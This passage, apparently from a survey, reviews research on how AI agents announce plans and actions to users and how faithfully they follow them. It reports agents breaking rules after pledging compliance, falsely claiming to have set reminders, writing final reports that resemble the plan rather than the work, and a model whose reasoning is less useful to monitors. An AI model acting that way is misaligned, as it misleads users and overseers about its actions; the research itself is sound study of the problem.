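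The example also shows a limitation of the algorithm, which selects only from actions the agent will take. An agent that means to delete the files without keeping a copy will list, sort, select and delete them. An agent that means to compress them first will also do all four. No action the deleting agent announces can therefore rule out a compressed copy, and the listener's belief in plain deletion gets no higher than 0.5. It would be useful for the agent to say "I won't keep a copy", and a language model could easily add such negative statements to the list of candidates.

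Persiani and Hellström found that, on average, the most informative actions were those that directly affected the goal, followed by those that best distinguished the agent's beliefs and plan from the alternatives. They reason that a listener who knows the goal can work out much of the plan without help. The most informative actions tend to come late in the plan, so in their tests on standard planning problems, reading the plan backwards was about as informative as the algorithm's choice for the first 10% of the actions. Reading it forwards, the order used in most step-by-step logs, was the least informative.

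The user study, reported in full in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), had 10 participants. Each saw 12 on-screen scenarios in which a warehouse robot had to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors, sometimes recharging on the way. The robot revealed its plan one sentence at a time. After each sentence, participants chose one of three possible goals or said they didn't know. The sentences came in plan order, reverse order or the algorithm's order, chosen at random for each scenario.

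In one scenario, the plan-order version opened with "I will navigate to the central corridor," while the algorithm's version opened with "I will grab a red circle." Plans averaged about nine actions. With the algorithm's order, 85% of participants' answers were correct once they had heard 20% of the plan, or roughly two sentences. To do as well, participants had to hear half the plan in reverse order and nearly all of it in plan order. They first answered correctly significantly earlier with the algorithm's order than with plan order (p = 0.0014) and, less decisively, than with reverse order (p = 0.04).

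The sample was only ten people, and it is unsurprising that people guess a goal sooner when the first sentences name parts of it. The lesson is still useful, because an agent's log normally begins with steps such as "Opening folder" and "Reading file list", which, like the central corridor, could lead to many goals. A user who reads only the first two lines of a log learns much more if those lines describe the result the agent is working toward.

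The method also treats every misunderstanding as equally bad. If the listener already thinks it 90% likely that the agent will empty the recycle bin, announcing it has a gain of only about 0.1. Yet a user who doesn't expect it could lose the only copy of something. An agent that acts on real files would have to consider both how informative a statement is and how much harm leaving it out could cause.

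### Updates from an in-car assistant

Products differ widely in how much they tell users. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding tool Cursor as nearly silent until it finishes, with details available on request. Manus, a general-purpose agent, narrates each step, and the search product Perplexity previews its steps but does not show intermediate results.

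To find out which approach people prefer, Kirmayr and colleagues put 45 employees of a car company in a stationary mock-up car with a voice assistant. Participants read out requests, such as one for directions to a man whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would run low. In one condition, the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning..." and stayed silent until it gave a full answer. In the other, it reported a planned step or a result every five seconds, in speech and on a screen, and then gave a shorter summary. Each task took 26 or 45 seconds, the same in both conditions. Participants did half the tasks while keeping a simulated car in its lane with mouse clicks.

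With updates, participants rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, although it took exactly as long. They also rated the experience more highly. Trust rose by about 0.3 points, an effect that was small and only just significant (p = 0.042). The researchers had expected workload to rise because the updates interrupted people more often, but reported workload fell by about 4 points out of 100. The fall came mainly from lower frustration, and mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly.

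These results support using updates to make waiting more pleasant, but they don't show that users understood the assistant better or would have corrected it sooner. The assistant followed a script with no planned mistakes for users to catch, so the rise in trust doesn't show whether people would also have trusted a faulty assistant more. The study also didn't test frequent but uninformative signals such as "working on it". Kirmayr and colleagues argue from earlier research that these would not be enough, because they show that the system received the request but not how it interpreted it.

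That argument fits the Bergheim task well. When the assistant says "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts," a user who meant a different Bergheim can object while it is still working. The silent version began its answer after 33 seconds, and the answer ended with "Starting navigation."

In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted plenty of detail at first and less as the assistant proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less." They wanted the detail back when a task was new, ambiguous or risky. For example, they wanted to check emails and messages to contacts, but not the choice of a fast-food stop. Many also wanted a mute button. Participants disagreed about whether the assistant should keep talking over music or in front of passengers.

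People stated these preferences after about an hour in a laboratory, and following them could make mistakes harder to catch. A user who has seen an agent archive files correctly thirty times will get short messages the next time, when a folder may contain something unusual. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that a system could judge its own reliability partly from how often users accept, interrupt or override it, but a user who has stopped reading the messages also accepts everything. It would be safer to set a minimum level of detail based on the stakes of the current action, regardless of past success.

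Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to tasks that take up to about a minute. They expect steady updates to overwhelm people when an agent works for many minutes, and they warn that updates may interfere when the user is doing a similar task, such as writing code alongside a coding agent.

### When to speak and in how much detail

In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) sort messages into three levels by how much of the agent's plan they cover. An operational message describes the immediate action ("moving report.docx"), a tactical one a short sequence of actions ("moving the old reports next"), and a strategic one the overall goal ("archiving everything older than a year"). They advise against mixing these levels in one message. They also recommend fuller explanations during planning or when much is uncertain, and brief ones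 during execution. They illustrate their proposals with worked scenarios but report no measurements from users.

Announcing every action produces mostly operational messages, which are the least informative kind by Persiani and Hellström's measure. It also gives users little time to react. A twenty-word sentence takes about five seconds to read, so if the agent deletes the files one second after announcing it, the user can't finish reading in time to prevent the deletion. The agent would have to pause before deleting the files or announce the deletion several steps earlier.

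An agent that speaks only at milestones gives the user less to read, but it should speak before important steps as well as after them. "I've found 40 files older than a year and will move them next" reports a result and gives the user a chance to object. Li and colleagues suggest that messages about future plans can wait for a lull in the user's work. For a software agent, that is sensible only if the lull comes before any action that is hard to undo.

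The quietest option is to speak only when something departs from the plan. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot worked somewhat like this, since it could push first and speak only if the person resisted. Participants who gave way after one clash never heard it talk. But the robot could detect disagreement through the table. A software agent gets no such signal from a user who is looking at another window, and it can't take silence as agreement. An agent that has misread "tidy" as "delete" also sees no deviation to report, because it is following its own plan.

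Reporting only deviations works only if the user saw the goal at the start. For the folder, the agent could reasonably state the goal and its limits in one sentence before the first action, give the number of files in another before moving them, and send a message immediately if it finds something unexpected, such as a file that another program is using. The remaining steps can go in a log that the user can open. Kirmayr and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would work better than a running commentary, because it compared updates at nearly every step with almost none.

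## Whether agents do what they announce

An announcement helps the user only if it predicts what the agent does next. The folder example used an invented mismatch rate of 5%. Measured rates run from under 1% to well over half, depending on which statement researchers compare with which action. An agent's words and actions can come apart in four places:

| Gap between | Example with the folder |
|---|---|
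| Reasoning and conclusion | The agent notes that some old files are still in use, then concludes that it should move them all |
| Conclusion and action | It concludes that it should move the files, then issues a command that deletes them |
| Plan and execution | It lists five steps, carries out three and goes on to something else |
| Promise and ability | It writes "I'll tidy this folder again on Friday", but nothing will start it running on Friday |

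### Single decisions

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the first two gaps in poker, because a program can work out a reasonable move for each hand. Language models played Texas Hold'em against one another in a simulator. In one version, the model reasoned step by step, wrote a line such as "DECISION: call", and then issued the command that the simulator carried out.

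Wang first identified each model's conclusion with a simple program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its conclusion in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. When Wang read the conclusion from the marked line instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

The higher figures came from a measurement error. A model weighing its options mentions several, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and a search for phrases easily picks the wrong one. The program also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's decisions. A user who skims a long trace could also mistake an option the agent rejected for the one it chose.

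The low rates apply to an easy case, though. The marked line comes just before the command, so the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. When an agent announces an action ten steps ahead, it has more chances to depart from what it announced.

Wang found that the real gap was between Haiku's reasoning and its conclusion. In a diagnostic version, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the estimated chance was below the break-even chance, raise if it was more than 0.05 above it, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the break-even chance at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

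Such slips made up a third of the 653 errors that Wang could classify. The others came from poor estimates of the odds or from hands where the choice was close. Almost all of the slips (99.5%) erred toward caution, which suggests that Haiku could do the comparison but that a general bias toward caution overrode the result. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the slips from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before answering, rarely made such slips.

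Readers could have predicted Haiku's action from its decision line alone, but from just its numbers and rule, they would have expected a raise. If an agent's message has to be short, the conclusion is the part to keep.

### What written reasoning controls

The reasoning can still influence what the agent does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a text grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They took part of the reasoning the model had written in one situation and pasted it into another, where the model had originally chosen a different move. The model then gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that the pasted reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move.

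Adding a single sentence could change the model's move. When the researchers added a line saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases. Changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, had much less effect. Edits aimed at a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits of the same size.

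So the text influences the action, but a reader may not learn the decision from it promptly. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the text. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice outright, the preference settled before the statement in all but one case, typically several hundred words earlier. A program could also force choices to warn the user sooner, but the preference changed six times on average before it settled, so many early warnings would be wrong.

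The model also sometimes chose a bad move even when it described its situation correctly. In three examples the researchers give, it answered correctly that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. These results come from one model and one grid, so the exact figures may not carry over to a browser or coding agent.

More capable models may reveal less in their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's wider tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning but says that developers also need ways to audit a model without it. Users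 still have good reason to stop an agent if its reasoning contains something alarming, but reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that the agent is behaving safely.

### Pledges and missing tool calls

In the poker game, the command came straight after the decision. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) separated the agent's statements further from its actions and put it under pressure, to test whether it behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a workplace scenario with several options and challenged whatever it chose. In some scenarios the pressure was urgency, and in others a manager wanted the rule broken.

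In all 5,760 runs with three models, the agents pledged strong compliance. In the standard condition, Gemma still broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Because every agent pledged, these "say-do gaps" are just the rates of rule-breaking. A user learns no more from the pledge than from the list of files in the folder example, because agents that go on to break the rules also make the pledge.

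Kang and colleagues note that a question about the specific scenario might have drawn more varied answers, though they didn't try one. Even a more informative answer might not show whether an agent will do what it says, because good behaviour in text may not extend to tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports this for safety, finding that a model whose text is safe can still make an unsafe call.

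Agents also sometimes answer without using their tools at all, whereas a poker player has to make some move. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models recognise that a task needs an outside tool with whether they call it. In the standard version of one large Qwen model, correct judgement with wrong action was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the version that reasons before answering, the difference was 1.96 points. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also places the bottleneck between knowing that a tool is needed and calling it. An agent that writes "I'll check the folder first" may therefore answer without checking it.

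### Declared plans

The mismatch is much larger for whole plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on simulated household chores (the ALFWorld benchmark), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). They compared three arrangements:

1. The agent chose one action at a time without a plan.
2. The agent wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it chose one action at a time.
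3. The agent declared what type of plan it wanted, and software built for that type controlled the order of work. The types were a fixed list, a list revised after each step, a tree of subtasks, and several rival plans to try.

For the second arrangement, a rule-based program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the program could score appeared in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

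| Runs that kept to the declared plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The 22–45% range in the paper's abstract excludes WebArena. It also excludes Gemma's 12.1% on software bugs, though this exclusion is not stated. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten.

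The test is strict because one skipped step fails the whole run, and even people find the runs hard to judge. Two annotators who checked 100 of the household runs had an agreement score of only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The exact percentages therefore aren't very reliable, but their decline with plan length is steep enough to take seriously.

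In the third arrangement, the software enforced the declared order, and agents also succeeded more often. With the best plan type for each benchmark, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on household chores and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. The 92% came from trying several rival plans and keeping the best result, but extra attempts don't help if the first one deletes the files in a folder. With a tree of subtasks, DeepSeek still reached 84% on the chores. Enforcing the order doesn't ensure that the agent finishes, however. With fixed lists, the three models completed every step in only 54% to 73% of chores before running out of permitted actions.

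In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason why a plan in the context has so little effect on what an agent does. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, most of which started with a plan written by developers: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. As error messages and file contents accumulate during a run, the plan gets less of the model's attention. When the plan was repeated every five steps, the agent violated it less often and succeeded more often.

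Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. With a plan, the instruction to reproduce the bug had led them to write a faulty test and then keep patching the code to satisfy it. Forcing an agent to always follow its plan would therefore be a mistake, but the agent needs to tell the user when it departs from the plan.

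An agent's final report is a poor guide to whether it did what it announced. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared stated plans, logs of tool calls and final messages from 5,851 real coding sessions. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven, partly because summaries leave out detail and sessions averaged about 65 tool calls. More worryingly, the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. The study doesn't establish how often reports were false, because the language model used to check claims accepted 66 out of 99, while a human reader accepted 36.

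### Promises the agent cannot keep

Some promises are false when the agent makes them. If a chatbot with no scheduler writes "I'll remind you tomorrow", it won't run again until the user sends another message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out. It also counts two related failures: claiming to have done something without doing it, and promising something feasible without making the tool call it needs.

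Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar tasks, and varied the tools available. With no tools and no information about when it would run, an agent built on one of four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses. Most of these failures were promises the agent could not keep, but in 8.7% of all responses the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as "Done! I've set a reminder".

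GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses. Its rate was low mostly because it explained what it couldn't do. It also judged its own answers, which makes the comparison with the small models less reliable. For the small models, the judging system tended to mark failures where human annotators found none, but discounting all such cases still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. About half came from templates, and the small models failed in only 26.2% of responses to requests drawn from voice-assistant commands.

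A scheduler cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8%. The agent still failed to make the scheduling call in 7.6% of the promises that required one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model when it runs and what it can remember, instructing it to call the right tool or say no, and checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones.

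| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Added refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instruct the model | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Checking and rewriting the reply did best on both measures, but it only makes the reply accurate and doesn't set the reminder. The user learns that no reminder will come tomorrow and has to arrange one some other way.

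### Tying the announcement to the tool call

The most direct safeguard is to generate the announcement from the tool call. If the agent has prepared a command to move 40 files to Archive, the surrounding program can hold the command, show the user "Moving 40 files to Archive", and then run it. The message can't name a different folder from the one in the command. Wang recommends that researchers ask for conclusions a program can check rather than infer them from prose, and the same advice applies to products.

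When an agent states a goal before its first step, there are no tool calls to check it against yet, so the program has to compare the goal with each call as it arrives. The program could use the labels from *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which compares the habits of different models. They cover an agent that calls a different tool from the one it declared, calls the right tool with different details, never makes the declared call, or makes a call it didn't declare. To limit false alarms, a call doesn't count as undeclared if earlier conversation explains it, or as omitted if the agent just thinks a little longer before making it.

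*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a similar "action mismatch", in which an action doesn't fit the purpose stated in the step just before it. That check alone would miss gradual drift, because every action can match the latest stated purpose while the run moves away from the plan. The program should therefore also keep the original goal and its limits, and compare the run with them.

Most runs depart from their plans somewhere, so reporting every departure would send the user too many messages. An extra search or a reread file can go in the log. The program should tell the user immediately about a call that breaks a stated limit, and limits are often easier to check than plans. If the agent has said it will delete nothing, the program can hold every delete command and show the user what has changed: "I said I would delete nothing, but 12 of these files are exact copies. Remove them?"

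The program can also add information from the log to the final report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for the report to list them all, including any that the agent's own summary leaves out.

A message taken from the tool call is only as informative as the call. "Running cleanup.sh" describes the command exactly but doesn't show the user that the script might empty the folder. To find out what the script will change, the program would have to inspect it or try it on a copy of the files first. If it can do neither, it should tell the user that the script's effects are unknown.

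## What an agent's display should show: the situation-awareness model

A message can accurately describe an agent's next command but leave out information the user needs. Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight to Lisbon, and the traveller asks an agent to get them there tonight. The message "Booking seat 14C on the 18:40 via Madrid" may be accurate, but the traveller can't tell from it why the agent chose that flight or how likely they are to miss the connection.

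Researchers who study how people work with machines approach this through situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The best-known theory, Mica Endsley's from 1995, divides it into three levels. A traveller in the terminal perceives that the flight is cancelled and that a queue is forming at the airline's desk. They comprehend that, together, these facts mean a planeload of people now wants a few spare seats. They project that the seats will run out before they reach the front. Each level builds on the one before, so a traveller who hasn't noticed the queue has no reason to expect the seats to run out.

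### Three levels of display

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied these levels to displays for people who supervise military robots. Their SAT model (situation-awareness-based agent transparency) sorts what an agent should display into three levels. For the flight, with invented details, the display might look like this:

| Level | What the agent displays | What the traveller sees |
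|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current state and planned actions | "Goal: Lisbon tonight. Holding a seat on the 18:40 via Madrid. Next: pay the €90 fare difference." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it is working under | "The direct flight lands at 00:20, and I took 'tonight' to mean before midnight." |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are | "Arrival 22:50. About a 1 in 5 chance of missing the connection, and the next flight is at 07:00. Paying gives up your refund." |

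Each level lets the traveller catch a different kind of mistake. A wrong city or date would show up at level 1. At level 2, a traveller who doesn't mind landing at 00:20 can see that the agent ruled out the better flight because of how it interpreted one word. Level 3 matters most to someone who has a meeting at nine the next morning or would rather have the refund.

Chen and colleagues don't think an agent always needs to show all three. An operator with little time may be able to decide from the proposed action and its likely outcome alone. If the airline will hold the seat for only two minutes, the traveller could reasonably skip the reasons and look at the price, the arrival time and the risk, but would then probably miss the assumption about midnight.

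Chen and colleagues judge a display by the decisions people make with it. People should accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The display's purpose is not to increase trust, and they write that a person who learns how unreliable an agent is should trust it less. They also list a case in which the operator rightly rejects the agent's plan but replaces it with another bad one. For example, a traveller might spot the risky connection on the way to Lisbon but switch to a flight from an airport they can't reach in time.

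### Measuring what the user knows

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to stop the task and ask. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screen and asks questions about what was going on. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was true at that moment. For the flight agent, the questions might be:

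- Which flight is the agent holding? (perception)
- Why did it pass over the direct flight? (comprehension)
- When will you arrive if you miss the connection? (projection)

The joystick experiment described earlier used a simple version of this when it paused each trial to question participants.

Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness, as the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does. Ratings are quick to collect, but a traveller who never noticed the assumption about midnight has no reason to rate their awareness low. A third option is to observe behaviour. Li and colleagues cite studies in which eye and head movements correlated strongly with scores on SAGAT and SART. Eye tracking can show that the traveller looked at the fare, but not that they understood what they would lose by paying it. Li and colleagues recommend combining methods because none covers all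 three levels well.

Freezing the task to question users is a limited way to test whether they can correct an agent in time. The agent stops too, so a correct answer shows what the user knew at that moment but not whether they would have acted before the agent paid. People who expect questions probably also watch more closely than they would at home.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that used the model. In one, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The simplest showed level 1 only, and the others added reasons, then projections, then uncertainty.

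The researchers measured situation awareness with questions in the style of SAGAT. Participants predicted the robot's next action better when the display included projections. They also understood its reasoning better with projections than with the reasons alone. This suggests that people work out why an agent is doing something partly from what the agent expects to happen. The effect was modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit. Workload was about the same with all four displays.

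Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested whether such information leads to better decisions. College students directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. Every student used three displays: one showed the basic plan, one added the reasons for it, and one added projections and uncertainty as well. The students completed eight missions with each display, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight.

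The students did best with the fullest display, both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting incorrect advice. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise. Chen and colleagues had expected the extra reading to increase the operator's workload.

The agent in this experiment made errors because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. Showing its reasons works well for this kind of error, because a student who had that information could compare it with the reasons and see what was missing. A flight agent that has no information about the traveller's morning meeting is in much the same position. The experiment is weaker evidence about an agent that has the right information but misunderstands it, for example by misreading the refund rules, because its reasons may look fine to a traveller who doesn't know the rules either.

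The 2018 review also describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues, which separated uncertainty from the other projections. Performance was again highest with the most information, and workload again did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. The review suggests they spent the extra time reading. The delay matters little unless the user is short of time, such as when the airline is about to release the seat.

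### When one more detail makes things worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied complacency, the tendency to go along with automation without checking it. The 2018 review describes two such experiments. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third group saw the reason and when RoboLeader had received the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

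In the experiment where participants knew little about the new route, the plain reason reduced complacency and improved their choices. Participants who also saw the time did about as badly as those given no reason. The review attributes this to ambiguity. A reader in a hurry might take "1 hour" to mean that the report was an hour old, that the fog was an hour away or that it would last an hour. The addition was only two words, so the problem was probably the wording rather than the amount of text. A flight agent that displays "€90, 2 h" would cause the same confusion.

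The two groups that made worse choices also reported more trust in RoboLeader, so a company that used a trust questionnaire to choose between these displays would have picked the wrong one.

In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons no longer helped much, and they seemed to hurt the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. A traveller who can already see both flights may gain little from the agent's explanation, and might even use it as an excuse not to compare them.

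*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the five studies that had varied the level of transparency by then. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but additional information sometimes reduced it. Effects on trust and on how usable people found the system were inconsistent. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another it rose when the display included reasons, and adding uncertainty made no difference. Only one of the five studies had measured situation awareness. Chen also co-wrote most of this work, so the model had little independent support at that point.

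The way an agent expresses uncertainty affects how people judge it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change in odds, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers. They also advise describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger risks when the same choice is described in terms of losses. For the flight, "an 80% chance of making the connection" and "a 20% chance of missing it" are the same forecast, but travellers may respond to them differently, so the agent might do better to give both.

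### Information in both directions

In the original SAT model, information goes only from the agent to the person. In the 2018 review's Dynamic SAT model, it goes both ways. The person and the agent share their goals, reasons and projections, and keep each other informed about which parts of the job each is handling. The person also has a privileged way to influence the agent's decisions. In the review's example, an agent lists three constraints behind its plan, and the operator, knowing that one doesn't matter, tells the agent to ignore it.

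The traveller could do the same by replying, "Landing after midnight is fine." The agent would drop the constraint and switch to the direct flight. The rest of the display would then have to change too, since the warning about missing a connection would no longer apply. The review describes these dependencies as loops. A new plan changes the relevant reasons and expected outcomes, and the agent revisits its plan when an expected outcome doesn't occur.

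The agent also needs to show its assumptions about the person. The supply robot did a little of this by displaying its estimate of what its squad was doing. A flight agent might write, "Assuming you're alone and have only hand luggage." A traveller with a suitcase can then correct the agent before it books a connection too short for checked bags.

None of the experiments in the review tested the full two-way version, and the review leaves its effect on performance to later studies. It also warns that a chat box for operators would require either extensive training or an agent that could reliably read natural language, an obstacle that language models have since largely removed.

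### What products leave out

Li and colleagues combine their scale of operational, tactical and strategic messages with two others, the level of transparency and the channel (sight, sound or touch). Each scale has three values, so together they form a grid of 27 cells. A delivery drone that beeps as it descends conveys its current state and immediate action by sound. A car that projects two possible routes onto the road, with the time and cost of each, conveys future plans and overall strategy by sight. A designer can place every message a product sends in this grid and look for empty cells.

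Li and colleagues' levels don't quite match those of the SAT model. They put goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put both at level 1. A product that lists its next steps therefore reaches level 3 under the first scheme but only level 1 under the second, so comparing claims about two products' transparency requires knowing which scheme each claim uses.

Li and colleagues say that sorting messages this way often reveals that a product neglects the deeper levels, but their evidence is about automated vehicles' heavy reliance on visual signals. The software products described earlier also seem to neglect these levels. In SAT terms, the plans and step-by-step updates in Magentic-UI, Manus and Perplexity are nearly all level 1, with some reasoning where the product displays it. None of the descriptions mentions level 3 information, such as a forecast of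 the outcome or of how sure the agent is. This is only a handful of products, but level 3 appears to be missing most often. Without a forecast, the traveller learns about the lost refund only after the agent has paid.

Adding the missing levels makes the display longer, and different people need different parts of it. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build and use multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. To book the flight, one agent might search, another check the traveller's calendar and a third pay. One interviewee wanted to see what each agent knew at every moment, because bad information could enter at any point. Another thought a clear account of how the system works and its pros and cons would serve users better. A third said that products advertise everything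 they can do but very rarely list what they can't.

Naik and colleagues conclude that the detail developers want could overwhelm users, while a summary written for users could leave out what an auditor needs. They base this judgement on what builders said, and did not measure overload or interview people who only use such systems. Their conclusion is still plausible, and the usual solution is a layered display, with a short summary on top and the full record underneath for anyone who opens it.

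A layered display still needs a rule for what goes in the top layer. One interviewee said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. Waiting until then works for finding the cause of a failure, but a traveller who sees nothing wrong won't open the log before the agent pays. The top layer should therefore show any assumption that would change the choice if it were wrong, such as "Direct flight excluded because it lands at 00:20". It should leave out details like the forty fares the agent compared.

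### Where the assumptions fail

The participants in these experiments sat at a screen to supervise the agent, and in the planning studies they had to decide on every recommendation. The traveller may be hurrying through a terminal or, like most people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, may prefer not to watch. Chen and colleagues also recommend special training in how to read extreme probabilities, which travellers won't take just to rebook a flight. Li and colleagues note that people who know a task well can infer an agent's intent from very little information, while people new to it need the reasons and forecasts spelled out. Inexperienced travellers would therefore have the most to read, even though they have the least practice with such displays.

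The tasks were also narrow enough that the designers knew in advance what mattered, such as fuel, travel time and weather, and could give each a place on the screen. A fixed panel for price, arrival time, connection and refund would likewise cover most flight rebookings. But a general-purpose agent may rebook a flight and then edit a spreadsheet, so no designer can prepare a panel for every consequence. The agent has to describe the consequences in words, and it may leave out one it hasn't considered.

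Forecasts are harder in open-ended work as well. An agent could estimate the risk of a missed connection from past flights, but it may have no similar record for estimating whether deleting a column will break someone else's spreadsheet. One builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed had tested having models estimate their confidence in their own replies, and had considered letting users hide replies below a chosen confidence level. This would help only if replies marked 80% were right about 80% of the time. When an agent has no basis for a number, "I don't know whether other sheets use this column" is more useful than a guess.

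The SAT model's most doubtful assumption for language models is that an agent can report its own reasons. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) traces the model to an older kind of agent that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit symbols. Such an agent is easy to explain because a program can search its log for the belief and the goal that led to an action. If the log contained the belief "the direct flight lands at 00:20" and the goal "arrive before midnight", those two entries would explain why the agent rejected that flight. A neural network has no such list of beliefs and goals. A language model can write out reasons, but they may not be what determined its action, as the previous section described. Mercado and colleagues used a simulated agent in their experiment, so they could make it display whatever each condition required. Their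 results show how much people gain from good reasons, but not whether a language model can supply them.

The program running the agent can show some level 2 information without relying on the model's account of itself. If the agent searched for flights with a filter for arrivals before midnight, that filter is in the tool call, and the program can display it next to the results. The traveller still won't know why the agent read "tonight" that way, but they can remove the filter without knowing.

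## Showing and editing the plan before the agent starts

In the flight example, the traveller could remove the agent's midnight filter only after the agent had searched with it. A search does no harm, but if the agent had begun by cancelling the old booking, the correction would have come too late. A plan preview avoids this by listing the intended steps before the agent takes the first one. The user can then read the plan slowly, change it or drop the task.

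The process usually goes like this:

1. The agent drafts a list of steps from the user's request.
2. The user approves the list, edits it or asks for another.
3. The agent turns each step into one or more tool calls and runs them.
4. If a result doesn't fit the plan, the agent or the user revises the remaining steps.

This depends on the user being able to recognise a bad plan by reading it, and on the agent keeping to the plan, which it often doesn't, as described earlier.

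### A plan shared in a document

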